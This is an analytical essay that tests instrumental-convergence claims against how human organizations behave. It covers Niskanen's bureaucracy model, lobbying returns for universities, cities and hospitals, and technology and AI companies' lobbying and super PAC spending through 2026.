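The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known argument that agencies grow larger than is useful. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) lists what a senior official might want: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, jobs to hand out, an agency that is easy to manage and the chance to make changes. Niskanen argued that a bigger budget helps with all of these, so officials with different aims will all try to maximize it, including those who care little about money and a lot about the public interest. This is a claim of instrumental convergence, although he didn't use the term, and he made it almost forty years before Omohundro made his.

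Niskanen developed the model in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. An agency, which he calls a bureau, gets its budget from a sponsor, such as a legislature. Suppose a bureau repairs $Q$ miles of road a year at a cost of 60 thousand dollars a mile, and the repairs are worth $100Q-Q^2$ thousand dollars to the legislature. One more mile is then worth about $100-2Q$ thousand dollars, which falls as $Q$ rises. The efficient amount is 20 miles, where the value of one more mile equals its cost.

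The head of the bureau wants the largest budget the legislature will approve. The legislature will pay up to the full value of the repairs, and the budget has to cover their cost:

$$100Q-Q^2\ge 60Q\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q\le 40$$

The budget is still rising at 40 miles, because $100Q-Q^2$ doesn't peak until 50. The bureau therefore repairs 40 miles, twice the efficient amount.

| Miles repaired | Value to the legislature | Cost | Value minus cost |
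|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (private monopoly) | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| 20 (efficient) | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 40 (budget-maximizing bureau) | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $0 |
| 50 (largest possible value) | $2.5 million | $3.0 million | −$0.5 million |

An auditor would find no waste at 40 miles, since every dollar goes into repairs. But the last mile is worth only about $20,000, and the losses on the second 20 miles cancel the gains on the first 20. If repairs cost only $30,000 a mile, the bureau would stop at 50 miles, where the budget peaks. It would receive $2.5 million for work that costs $1.5 million, and Niskanen calls the difference "fat".

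### What the result depends on

The model assumes that the legislature knows what the roads are worth but not what they cost to repair. It also assumes that the bureau can make the legislature choose between the whole programme and no repairs at all.

Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, which means charging the most the legislature would pay for each successive mile. If the bureau had to charge $60,000 for every mile and let the legislature choose how many to buy, the legislature would buy 20.

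The assumption about refusal matters just as much. *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"* (Cornejo Rallo, 2021) describes an objection by the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who asked what a sponsor gets if it turns the offer down. It can often keep last year's budget. Suppose the legislature paid $1.2 million for 20 miles last year and came out $400,000 ahead. It will reject any offer that leaves it less than $400,000 ahead, and every larger programme would. The bureau therefore can't grow unless roads become more valuable or cheaper to repair.

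Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* models an agency and the legislature that funds it as bargaining with each other. In the model, an agency that maximizes its budget doesn't necessarily produce too much, and the growth of government depends mainly on the legislature. The frequent closure of American agencies suggests that the bodies funding them are not passive in practice.

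### Slack instead of size

In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger pointed out that a budget spent entirely on output leaves nothing for the comforts that were supposed to make officials want a big budget. At 40 miles, the whole budget goes into roads. Officials who want spare staff, pleasant offices or an easier job need slack, which is the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work.

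If the legislature still pays the full value of the repairs, the slack in the example is $40Q-Q^2$ thousand dollars. It is greatest at 20 miles, where the bureau receives $1.6 million for $1.2 million of work. An official who cared only about slack would therefore choose the efficient size and overcharge for it. One who wanted both slack and size would choose a length between 20 and 40 miles.

Niskanen accepted the criticism and revised his model in 1975. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013) explains that civil service rules stop officials from taking budget slack as income, so they spend it on perks or use it to avoid pushing staff hard. Officials also have a reason to hide the slack, because a legislature that discovered the agency's true costs might cut its next budget.

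An agency could use its slack for almost anything, as a company could use its cash reserve. But officials in this model spend it on their own comfort, which does not advance the agency's mission.

Growth doesn't seem to raise officials' pay much either. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, looked at a random sample of federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Civil service rules insulate most of them from changes in their agency's budget. This weakens the link Niskanen draws between budgets and pay, though pay is only one of the motives he lists.

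### Officials who prefer small agencies

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about the status and quality of their work than about the size of their budgets. He thought they wanted to advise ministers in a small, elite office near the centre of power. A larger pensions budget does little for the official in charge of it, since the money goes to pensioners. Dunleavy therefore expected senior officials to move routine work out of their agencies, even if this shrank their budgets, a strategy he called bureau-shaping.

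From 1988 the British government moved much of its routine administration into separate bodies called Next Steps agencies. Niskanen's budget-maximizing model can't easily explain why senior officials largely went along with this. In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments to test Dunleavy's explanation, which they judged a significant advance on Niskanen's but still flawed. Politicians had played the main part in creating the agencies, some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials did more of it after the reform. Former officials may misremember or conceal their motives, but the change in their duties is harder to dispute.

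An American survey also casts doubt on budget maximization. In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the views of senior federal executives with those of the public on 15 areas of spending. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives were more supportive than the public of higher spending in only two areas, the environment and foreign aid. Forty-seven percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Officials at the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care and AIDS research, even though both were part of their department's work. An official can express such views in a survey and still ask Congress for more money, so Dolan's results are better evidence about what officials want than about how agencies behave.

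### Agencies that turn work down

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought agencies often want autonomy more than growth. An agency with a clear task and few rivals can work with little interference, while a new task may bring new critics and staff with a different outlook. A reader's summary on Goodreads gives examples from Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989). J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, the army supported the creation of a separate air force in 1947, and the Social Security Administration tried to avoid taking on disability payments. Drug investigations offered many chances for bribery, and the Kirkus review of Wilson's earlier book *The Investigators* mentions Hoover's wish to keep his agents away from temptation.

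Each of these agencies resisted work that would probably have brought more money and staff. That counts against the pursuit premise for resources but supports it for two other instrumental goals. Hoover was protecting the FBI's freedom from interference and its existing purpose and culture. Protecting the second resembles what Bostrom calls keeping one's final goals. An overseer might worry more about an agent that values its autonomy than about one that wants a larger budget. But Wilson chose his cases to illustrate an argument, so they don't show how often agencies refuse new work.

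In 1991 the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion edited a volume of studies on whether officials maximize budgets, covering budget outcomes, officials' votes and political attitudes, and the effect of public sector unions. The volume summarizes the first two decades of tests, whose results Weimer describes as mixed. He adds that the budget-maximizing model is hard to test because its predictions depend on how closely the sponsor supervises the agency. Niskanen later recognized that some officials are zealots for their agency's work. A zealot for good roads and an official who wanted a bigger office would both ask for a bigger budget, so one can't tell from budget requests alone which of them runs the agency.

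### Legal limits on charities

American charities face legal limits on political influence that companies don't. A charity that wants to keep its tax exemption can't support or oppose candidates for office, so it can't run a PAC. It may lobby within limits set by one of two tests. Under the older test, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, which the law doesn't define numerically. Most charities other than churches can instead choose a test based on spending, which lets them spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget on lobbying and lower percentages above that, up to a total of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance can be spent on urging the public to contact legislators.

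A charity reaches the ceiling once its budget is $17 million, so the rule restricts large charities far more than small ones. Under this test, a hospital group that spends $5 billion a year could put only 0.02 percent of it into lobbying. That is less than half the share of revenue that Bombardini and Trebbi estimated for large companies' total spending on political influence. The group could choose the vaguer test instead, but then it wouldn't know exactly where the limit was. A charity with a budget of $500,000 could spend $100,000 on lobbying, but hardly any spend that much. The law may therefore explain why a big charity lobbies less than a company of the same size, but small charities must have other reasons, such as cost.

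### Universities and earmarks

An earmark is a sum that legislators write into a spending bill for a named recipient. Universities that receive one don't have to compete for the money before a panel of scientists. The practice began in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help get money for a nutrition centre. The lobbyists then offered the same service to other universities, and by 2001 academic earmarks had grown from less than $17 million a year to nearly $1.7 billion.

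de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, studied 2,382 nonprofit institutions from 1997 to 1999. Universities suit this kind of research because they have few other ways to influence Congress, and because an earmark states exactly who gets how much. The average university that lobbied spent about $126,000 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks, or about $15 for every dollar. But this ratio has the same flaw as the $220 estimate for the 2004 tax holiday, since some of those universities would have received earmarks anyway.

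To estimate how lobbying affects earmarks, de Figueiredo and Silverman compared universities that spent different amounts on lobbying, adjusting for their quality, size and local politics. They also used each university's overhead rate, the percentage that federal grants add for running costs. A university with a high rate gains more from an earmark, so it has more reason to lobby, but legislators probably don't know the rate and wouldn't reward it.

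The return depended almost entirely on who represented the university. The average lobbying university got $11 to $17 for each dollar it spent on lobbying if its senator sat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, and $20 to $36 if its representative sat on the equivalent House committee. Without either, the return was indistinguishable from zero. In the published version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) estimated that 10 percent more lobbying brought universities 2.8 percent more in earmarks if they had a member on the House committee and 3.5 percent more if they had one on the Senate committee.

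These returns are averages, and the first few dollars of lobbying seem to produce most of the effect. In the 2002 version, one more dollar of lobbying brought in about $1.29 for a university represented by a House committee member and $1.00 for one represented by a Senate committee member. De Figueiredo and Silverman couldn't statistically distinguish either figure from exactly $1.00, the point at which a university seeking as much money as possible would stop adding to its lobbying. This fits the idea that universities deliberately calculate how much to spend, though the result depends partly on the paper's assumption about how quickly returns fall.

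About 95 percent of universities with a member on either committee did no lobbying in a given year. De Figueiredo and Silverman suggest that some may not have considered earmarks a legitimate way to fund research. The best research universities also tended to receive less in earmarks, perhaps because they preferred to compete for grants. About 7 percent of universities without a committee member lobbied anyway, with no detectable return.

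Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) cites figures from The Chronicle of Higher Education showing that universities' lobbying spending rose from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003. Universities may have worked out for themselves that lobbying was worthwhile, or they may have copied other universities.

The study supports the payoff premise only if money helps a university teach and do research. Money usually does, but an earmark pays for whatever the legislator approved, which may not be what the university most needs.

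### Cities

Cities also pay lobbyists to get federal money. *The Returns to Lobbying* describes a New York Times investigation of 44 local governments that used the same lobbying firm between 2001 and 2006. They received an average of $18.41 in earmarks for each dollar they paid. One Florida city paid $5,000 a month and got more than $1.5 million for sewers and other public works. Two others, North Miami Beach and Homestead, together received $13 million, while Florida cities of similar size without lobbyists received nothing. The cities that hired lobbyists may have had better projects or connections, so the $18.41 probably overstates what the lobbying achieved.

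The political scientists Rebecca Goldstein and Hye Young You studied more than 13,800 lobbying reports that cities of over 25,000 people filed between 1999 and 2012. Cities lobbied the federal government more when their politics differed from their state's. Goldstein and You argue that such a city can't rely on its state for the services its residents want, so it looks for money in Washington. They also found that lobbying brought in considerably more than it cost, after allowing for the fact that cities choose whether to lobby.

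This is some of the better evidence for the cause premise. A city that lobbies because its state won't help is using influence as a means, and copying other cities would be less likely to produce that pattern. Cities also have a wide range of purposes, from policing to parks. But their elected leaders want to win the next election, and federally funded projects such as new sewers also help them do that.

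### Nonprofit hospitals

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because charities, governments and investors all run them. The legal scholar Jill Horwitz compared the services that American urban hospitals offered between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, such as heart surgery, and government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, such as psychiatric emergency care. Nonprofits were usually in between. These differences give the diversity premise some support, though income also matters to nonprofit hospitals.

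Public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals share many political aims. The American Hospital Association, which represents all three, has reported spending more than $20 million a year on federal lobbying in recent years, so it is among the largest spenders in Washington, though not all of that spending is on behalf of nonprofits. In 2010 Congress stopped most new doctor-owned hospitals from treating Medicare patients and limited the growth of existing ones. The association and the Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, both supported these limits and have since opposed lifting them. They argue that doctors who own hospitals send the most profitable patients to their own facilities. That may be true, but limits on new competitors are also one of the main things Stigler said industries want from the state.

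Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals lobby differently where their sources of income differ. The federal 340B programme gives discounts on medicines to hospitals that treat many poor patients, but for-profit hospitals can't take part. Nonprofit hospitals lobby hard to protect it. Their lobbying would look the same whether they spent the savings on free care or on a new wing in a rich suburb.

### Who gains from growth

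Growth can serve an organization's mission, its managers or its funder. If a university lobbies for a laboratory to improve its research, and the laboratory does improve it, the case supports all three premises: pursuit, payoff and cause. If the university's president wanted the laboratory to get a higher salary, the case is evidence about the president rather than the university. The same distinction applies to company managers who expand past the point where growth is profitable.

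An organization may grow because its funder wants it to, without having pursued growth itself. De Figueiredo and Silverman's simplest estimates that separate lobbying from representation suggest that a member on an appropriations committee was worth roughly $107,000 to $147,000 a year to the average university in the member's state or district, even if the university did no lobbying. Legislators apparently like to direct money to the places they represent. Niskanen made a similar point about suppliers, who sell more to a bureau when it produces too much and so have a reason to defend its budget. A researcher who saw only that these organizations had grown could easily attribute to them goals that belonged to their funders or suppliers.

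Because managers and funders often gain from growth, an organization that turns down money or work is more likely to be acting on its mission than one that accepts them. The FBI's refusal of drug cases and leading universities' apparent reluctance to seek earmarks suggest that a mission can limit the pursuit of resources. However, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover was also protecting his reputation, and the universities could be selective because they were good at winning grants.

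## Technology companies in Washington, 1998 to 2026

American technology companies mostly ignored Washington until the 1990s, and some of them are now among its biggest lobbying spenders. Detailed disclosure records go back almost as far, so we can check whether each company started lobbying before or after the government threatened it. Two of the newest companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also help test the diversity premise, because their founders gave them public missions: roughly, to make sure that very capable AI benefits everyone (OpenAI) and that it arrives safely (Anthropic).

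### Microsoft before and after its antitrust case

Microsoft was 20 years old when it opened a Washington lobbying office in 1995, with a single lobbyist. Federal regulators had been investigating its business practices for about five years. In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, accusing it of using its control of Windows to shut out a rival web browser. OpenSecrets puts the company's lobbying spending that year at roughly $4 million, and Microsoft spent an average of more than $6 million a year between 1998 and 2006.

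In 1999 The Washington Post reported that Microsoft was lobbying Congress to cut the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division, which was suing the company. The cut could help Microsoft only by weakening antitrust enforcement, so this is clearer evidence of a company trying to escape an overseer than most lobbying is, though the lawsuit gave Microsoft an urgent reason. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court overturned that order a year later, and the government then settled under a new president.

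### Google, Amazon and Facebook

Google started lobbying much earlier in its life. According to OpenSecrets, it spent $80,000 on lobbying in 2003, when it was five years old, and about $5 million in 2010. Its chief executive in those years, Eric Schmidt, had run one of Microsoft's competitors during the antitrust case, so he had seen what could happen to a company with few political allies in Washington. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad antitrust investigation of Google in 2011, and Google's lobbying spending rose to about $18 million in 2012. Some of the increase was probably due to Google's fight against a copyright bill. The FTC closed the investigation in January 2013 without suing, but Google's spending stayed far above its 2010 level.

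Amazon was lobbying nearly two decades before the government began to investigate its market power. It spent about $2.5 million on lobbying in 2012 and more than $14 million in 2018. In those years it expanded into cloud computing for government agencies, delivery drones and groceries, so officials' decisions could help or hurt more of its business.

Facebook, now Meta, spent more on lobbying as the regulatory threat to it grew. It spent about $200,000 in 2009, when privacy groups were complaining to the FTC about its settings, and $1.35 million in 2011, when it settled the resulting case. In 2020, when the FTC sued to break it up, it spent nearly $20 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry.

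| Company | Founded | Began lobbying | First broad federal antitrust inquiry | Lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1975 | 1995 | 1990 | $9.36 million |
| Amazon | 1994 | About 2000 | 2019 | $17.89 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | 1998 | 2003 | 2011 | $13.10 million |
| Facebook (Meta) | 2004 | 2009 | 2019 | $26.29 million |

All three of the younger companies hired prominent former officials. Facebook recruited Joel Kaplan, a former White House deputy chief of staff, in 2011, a few months before its FTC settlement. Google put the former congresswoman Susan Molinari in charge of its Washington office in 2012, and Amazon hired President Obama's former press secretary, Jay Carney, in 2015.

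### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and reported its first lobbying spending, $260,000, in 2023, the year after it released ChatGPT. By mid-2024 it had 15 contract lobbyists, including former senator Norm Coleman, up from three a year earlier, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. PowerMap (2026) puts its 2024 lobbying spending at $1.76 million, and PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* reports a record $2.22 million for the first half of 2026.

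Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, began lobbying only two years later. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.97 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, spent $1.25 million that quarter. Anthropic's public mission has evidently not made it lobby less than an ordinary company of its size.

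OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. These growth rates are probably more reliable than the total. Stan's second-quarter figures for the three companies add up to $4.42 million, and a 22 percent increase would bring that to only $5.4 million. The higher total may count outside lobbying firms' fees twice. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

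It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic count as organizations with different goals. Both are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But they have also raised enormous sums from investors and plan to sell shares to the public. Much of what they lobby on, such as copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, would interest any profit-seeking AI company.

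Lobbying for safety rules has a different weakness as evidence of convergence. If Anthropic's final goal is for AI development to go safely, changing AI policy is close to being part of that goal, as changing wildlife policy is for the Center for Biological Diversity. Anthropic's lobbying on defence procurement and AI in health care is better evidence, because there it appears to want customers, as other companies do.

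### Companies that ask for oversight

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told them that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Henshall (2024) found that many companies across the industry said in public that they would cooperate with regulation, but tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

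Anthropic has asked for binding rules more consistently. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some critics see this kind of support as self-interested. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column by Carney (2026), argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulation because it is the "father" of the rules.

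Macedoni and Weinberger's model gives a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's support for SB 53, since a fixed cost of compliance hurts small companies most. But the law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic, so start-ups avoid most of the cost. The law might still benefit Anthropic by making its rivals publish safety plans, as it already did. Its support is therefore only modest evidence that its goals differ from its rivals' goals.

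### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test, because its stated principles conflicted with its income. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

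An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A company that wanted only money and the government's goodwill would probably have given in. The stand may have pleased some customers and employees, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that to make up for a fight with the US government. The case therefore gives some support to the diversity premise and counts against the pursuit premise for resources.

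It less clearly counts against the pursuit premise for influence. Anthropic was trying to keep a say in how its most powerful customer used its product. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Like Hoover's FBI, Anthropic seems to have put control over its work ahead of growth.

### Super PACs on both sides

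In July 2025 the Senate removed from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The next month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that advocates light regulation and a single national framework overriding state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its other large donors. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's own lobbying.

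A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026 and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given $40 million by the election. The two networks disagree less than their spending implies. Both support some guardrails, and they differ most over whether federal law should override state law, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

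Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so groups with opposing aims chose almost the same method. This resembles the hide-and-seek experiment, in which both teams learned to control the blocks, except that the two networks didn't arrive at their method independently. Public First positioned itself against Leading the Future, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI donors as "closely tracking" the model that the cryptocurrency industry used in earlier elections. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had also been one of the main funders of the cryptocurrency effort.

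### What the money won

Gage puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour tougher rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), so the $27.9 million figure may be too low.

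The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's money didn't produce a winner who opposed AI safety rules.

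In the November general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two other competitive races that the network entered and lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the only one. Most of the network's wins were in safe seats.

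Wins by candidates who were already favourites can make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC network, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so each network's record may reflect which party it backed more than the effect of its spending. Gage makes the same point about a third set of groups, which opposed candidates friendly to the AI industry. All 11 candidates those groups targeted lost.

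Even a super PAC that wins few races can be useful to its donors if legislators fear it. Hashim thinks the midterms weakened this threat as well, and that a strong federal AI law is now much more likely. The money may also have helped the industry's opponents. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counted 136 races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight wanted to find this, but the advertisements are easy to check, and some attacked candidates for accepting help from AI super PACs. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

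The money seems to have worked better where voters weren't thinking about AI. Before a Texas primary in March, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI, and he won the nomination (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

Leading the Future's spending looks like a poor investment for its donors so far, which counts against the premise that this kind of influence pays off. The donors had reason to expect better, because Fairshake had claimed credit in 2024 for defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator whom the cryptocurrency industry disliked. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

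### A catalogue of 249 instances

Lobbying reports and election records leave out many methods of influencing policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 such methods, including meeting privately, sponsoring research, retaliating against whistleblowers and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Seventy-five came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had compiled because the articles concerned capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The movement of officials into or out of industry appeared in 24 percent of the hand-picked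 articles and 5 percent of the Reuters ones, for a total of ten cases, six of them American. Birhane and colleagues also mention Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral.

Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the instances on which they couldn't agree, but another team might well reach a different final count.

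The study's definition of capture is also much looser than Carpenter and Moss's. Alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law are among the most common instances it counts, but a company can break a law without changing it. Birhane and colleagues say they aren't measuring how much capture occurs, though their catalogue shows that AI companies use many of the methods tobacco, oil and drug companies used before them. The catalogue doesn't compare AI companies with organizations that have other goals, so it adds little to the case for convergence.

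### Strategy, imitation or reaction

Microsoft started lobbying after the government had moved against it, but Google and Amazon were lobbying years before their antitrust inquiries, which suggests that lobbying is not only a reaction to threats. The time from founding to first lobbying also fell from 20 years at Microsoft to about five at Google and Facebook and two at Anthropic. Later companies seem to have learned from Microsoft's trouble with the government.

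Threats explain changes in lobbying spending better than they explain why companies start lobbying. Nvidia's spending grew sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, while it was fighting limits on its chip sales to China. Anthropic increased its spending by 26 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, when it was already in dispute with the Pentagon and, in June, faced new export controls from the Commerce Department. OpenAI, which faced government delays to its latest model, increased its spending by almost 18 percent. Over the same months, spending by the large established technology companies barely changed, and Meta cut its spending by 15 percent. If AI companies were mainly copying one another, we wouldn't expect the increases to be concentrated among those under threat.

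The number of newcomers fits imitation better. Henshall reports that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, although Congress had passed no major law on it. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. Lobbying firms had an interest in persuading them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) estimates that these firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. But all these organizations had also seen the same news about AI, and many may have decided separately that they had something at stake.

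The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which songwriters and music publishers own, paid more to registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic or Apple did, according to Bloomberg Government. AI systems that learn from its members' songs threaten their royalties. ASCAP was defending those royalties in Washington long before anyone there lobbied about AI, so it can't have got the idea of lobbying from technology companies.

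Reaction to a threat therefore best explains Microsoft's lobbying and most of the recent surges. For the companies that began early, the dates don't show whether they were acting strategically or imitating others. A company that hires lobbyists in its second year because Microsoft waited until its twentieth has copied its predecessors, but it has also worked out that influence will be useful before it knows exactly what for.

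## Selection, imitation or deliberate strategy

Technology companies may have begun lobbying because they calculated that it would benefit them or because they copied other companies. The dates on which they began fit both explanations, but only calculation would support the cause premise. Organizations that lobby may also outlast those that don't, or lobbying may benefit people inside an organization whether or not it benefits the organization. These four explanations lead to different predictions.

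| Explanation | How the habit spreads | What happens if it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strategy | Organizations take it up when the stakes rise | They soon give it up |
| Selection | Organizations that have it survive or grow more, and few organizations change their ways | It fades only as those organizations shrink or close |
| Imitation and conformity | Organizations take it up after their peers do, or because laws, funders or professions expect it | They keep it as long as their peers do |
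| Insiders' interests | It grows after an organization hires people who do it for a living | Those people defend it |

More than one of these can be true of the same company.

### Selection without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms can't maximize profit because nobody knows which of several possible results a choice will have. The market still keeps the firms that make a profit and removes those that make losses, whatever their reasoning. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

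Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has filling stations, so an economist who knows this can predict that everyone still driving after a while will be on that road. Those drivers were lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If the filling stations moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change without any driver choosing a new route.

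Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend treating businesses as if they maximized profit, since those that came nowhere near doing so would probably not last. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, draw the same "as if" conclusion from Alchian. This conclusion is enough for an economist who wants to predict prices, but not for the cause premise, which is about why firms behave as they do.

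The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied selection to organizations of all kinds in 1977. They thought that past investments, internal politics and custom keep most organizations from changing much, so a population of organizations changes mainly as some close and others open. Charities and agencies don't need profits, but they need income. Selection could therefore favour the ones with allies in the legislature, even if nobody in them ever considered whether such allies would be useful. This is a serious rival to instrumental convergence because it could also explain why organizations with different final goals behave similarly.

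Long survival is also weak evidence of skill or effort. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the scores are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A company that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way, and we can't judge whether it was without knowing how many companies started out.

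### How long selection would take

Suppose 10 percent of firms lobby, and lobbying improves their relative odds of survival by 2 percent a year. No firm ever changes its behaviour, and new firms lobby in the same proportion as existing ones. The ratio of lobbying to non-lobbying firms starts at 1 to 9, so it has to grow ninefold before half of all firms lobby:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 1.02^{\,t}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln 9}{\ln 1.02}\approx 111\text{ years}$$

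This is a year-by-year version of the replicator equation, a standard model of selection that *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies to traders. If $x$ is the share of firms with a habit and $\Delta$ is their advantage in growth rate, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,\Delta$$

The equation doesn't assume that anybody optimizes. It also implies that a rare habit spreads slowly at first, because $x$ is small.

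American companies took up lobbying much faster than this. *The Business of America is Lobbying* (Drutman 2015) reports that few corporations had their own lobbyists before the 1970s and that large ones learned to "play the Washington game" over about four decades. Much of the change seems to have come early. *Winner-Take-All Politics* (Hacker and Pierson 2010) reports that 175 firms had registered lobbyists in 1971 and nearly 2,500 did in 1982, an increase of about 27 percent a year. The registration law was loose at the time, so some of the firms that registered after 1971 may already have been lobbying.

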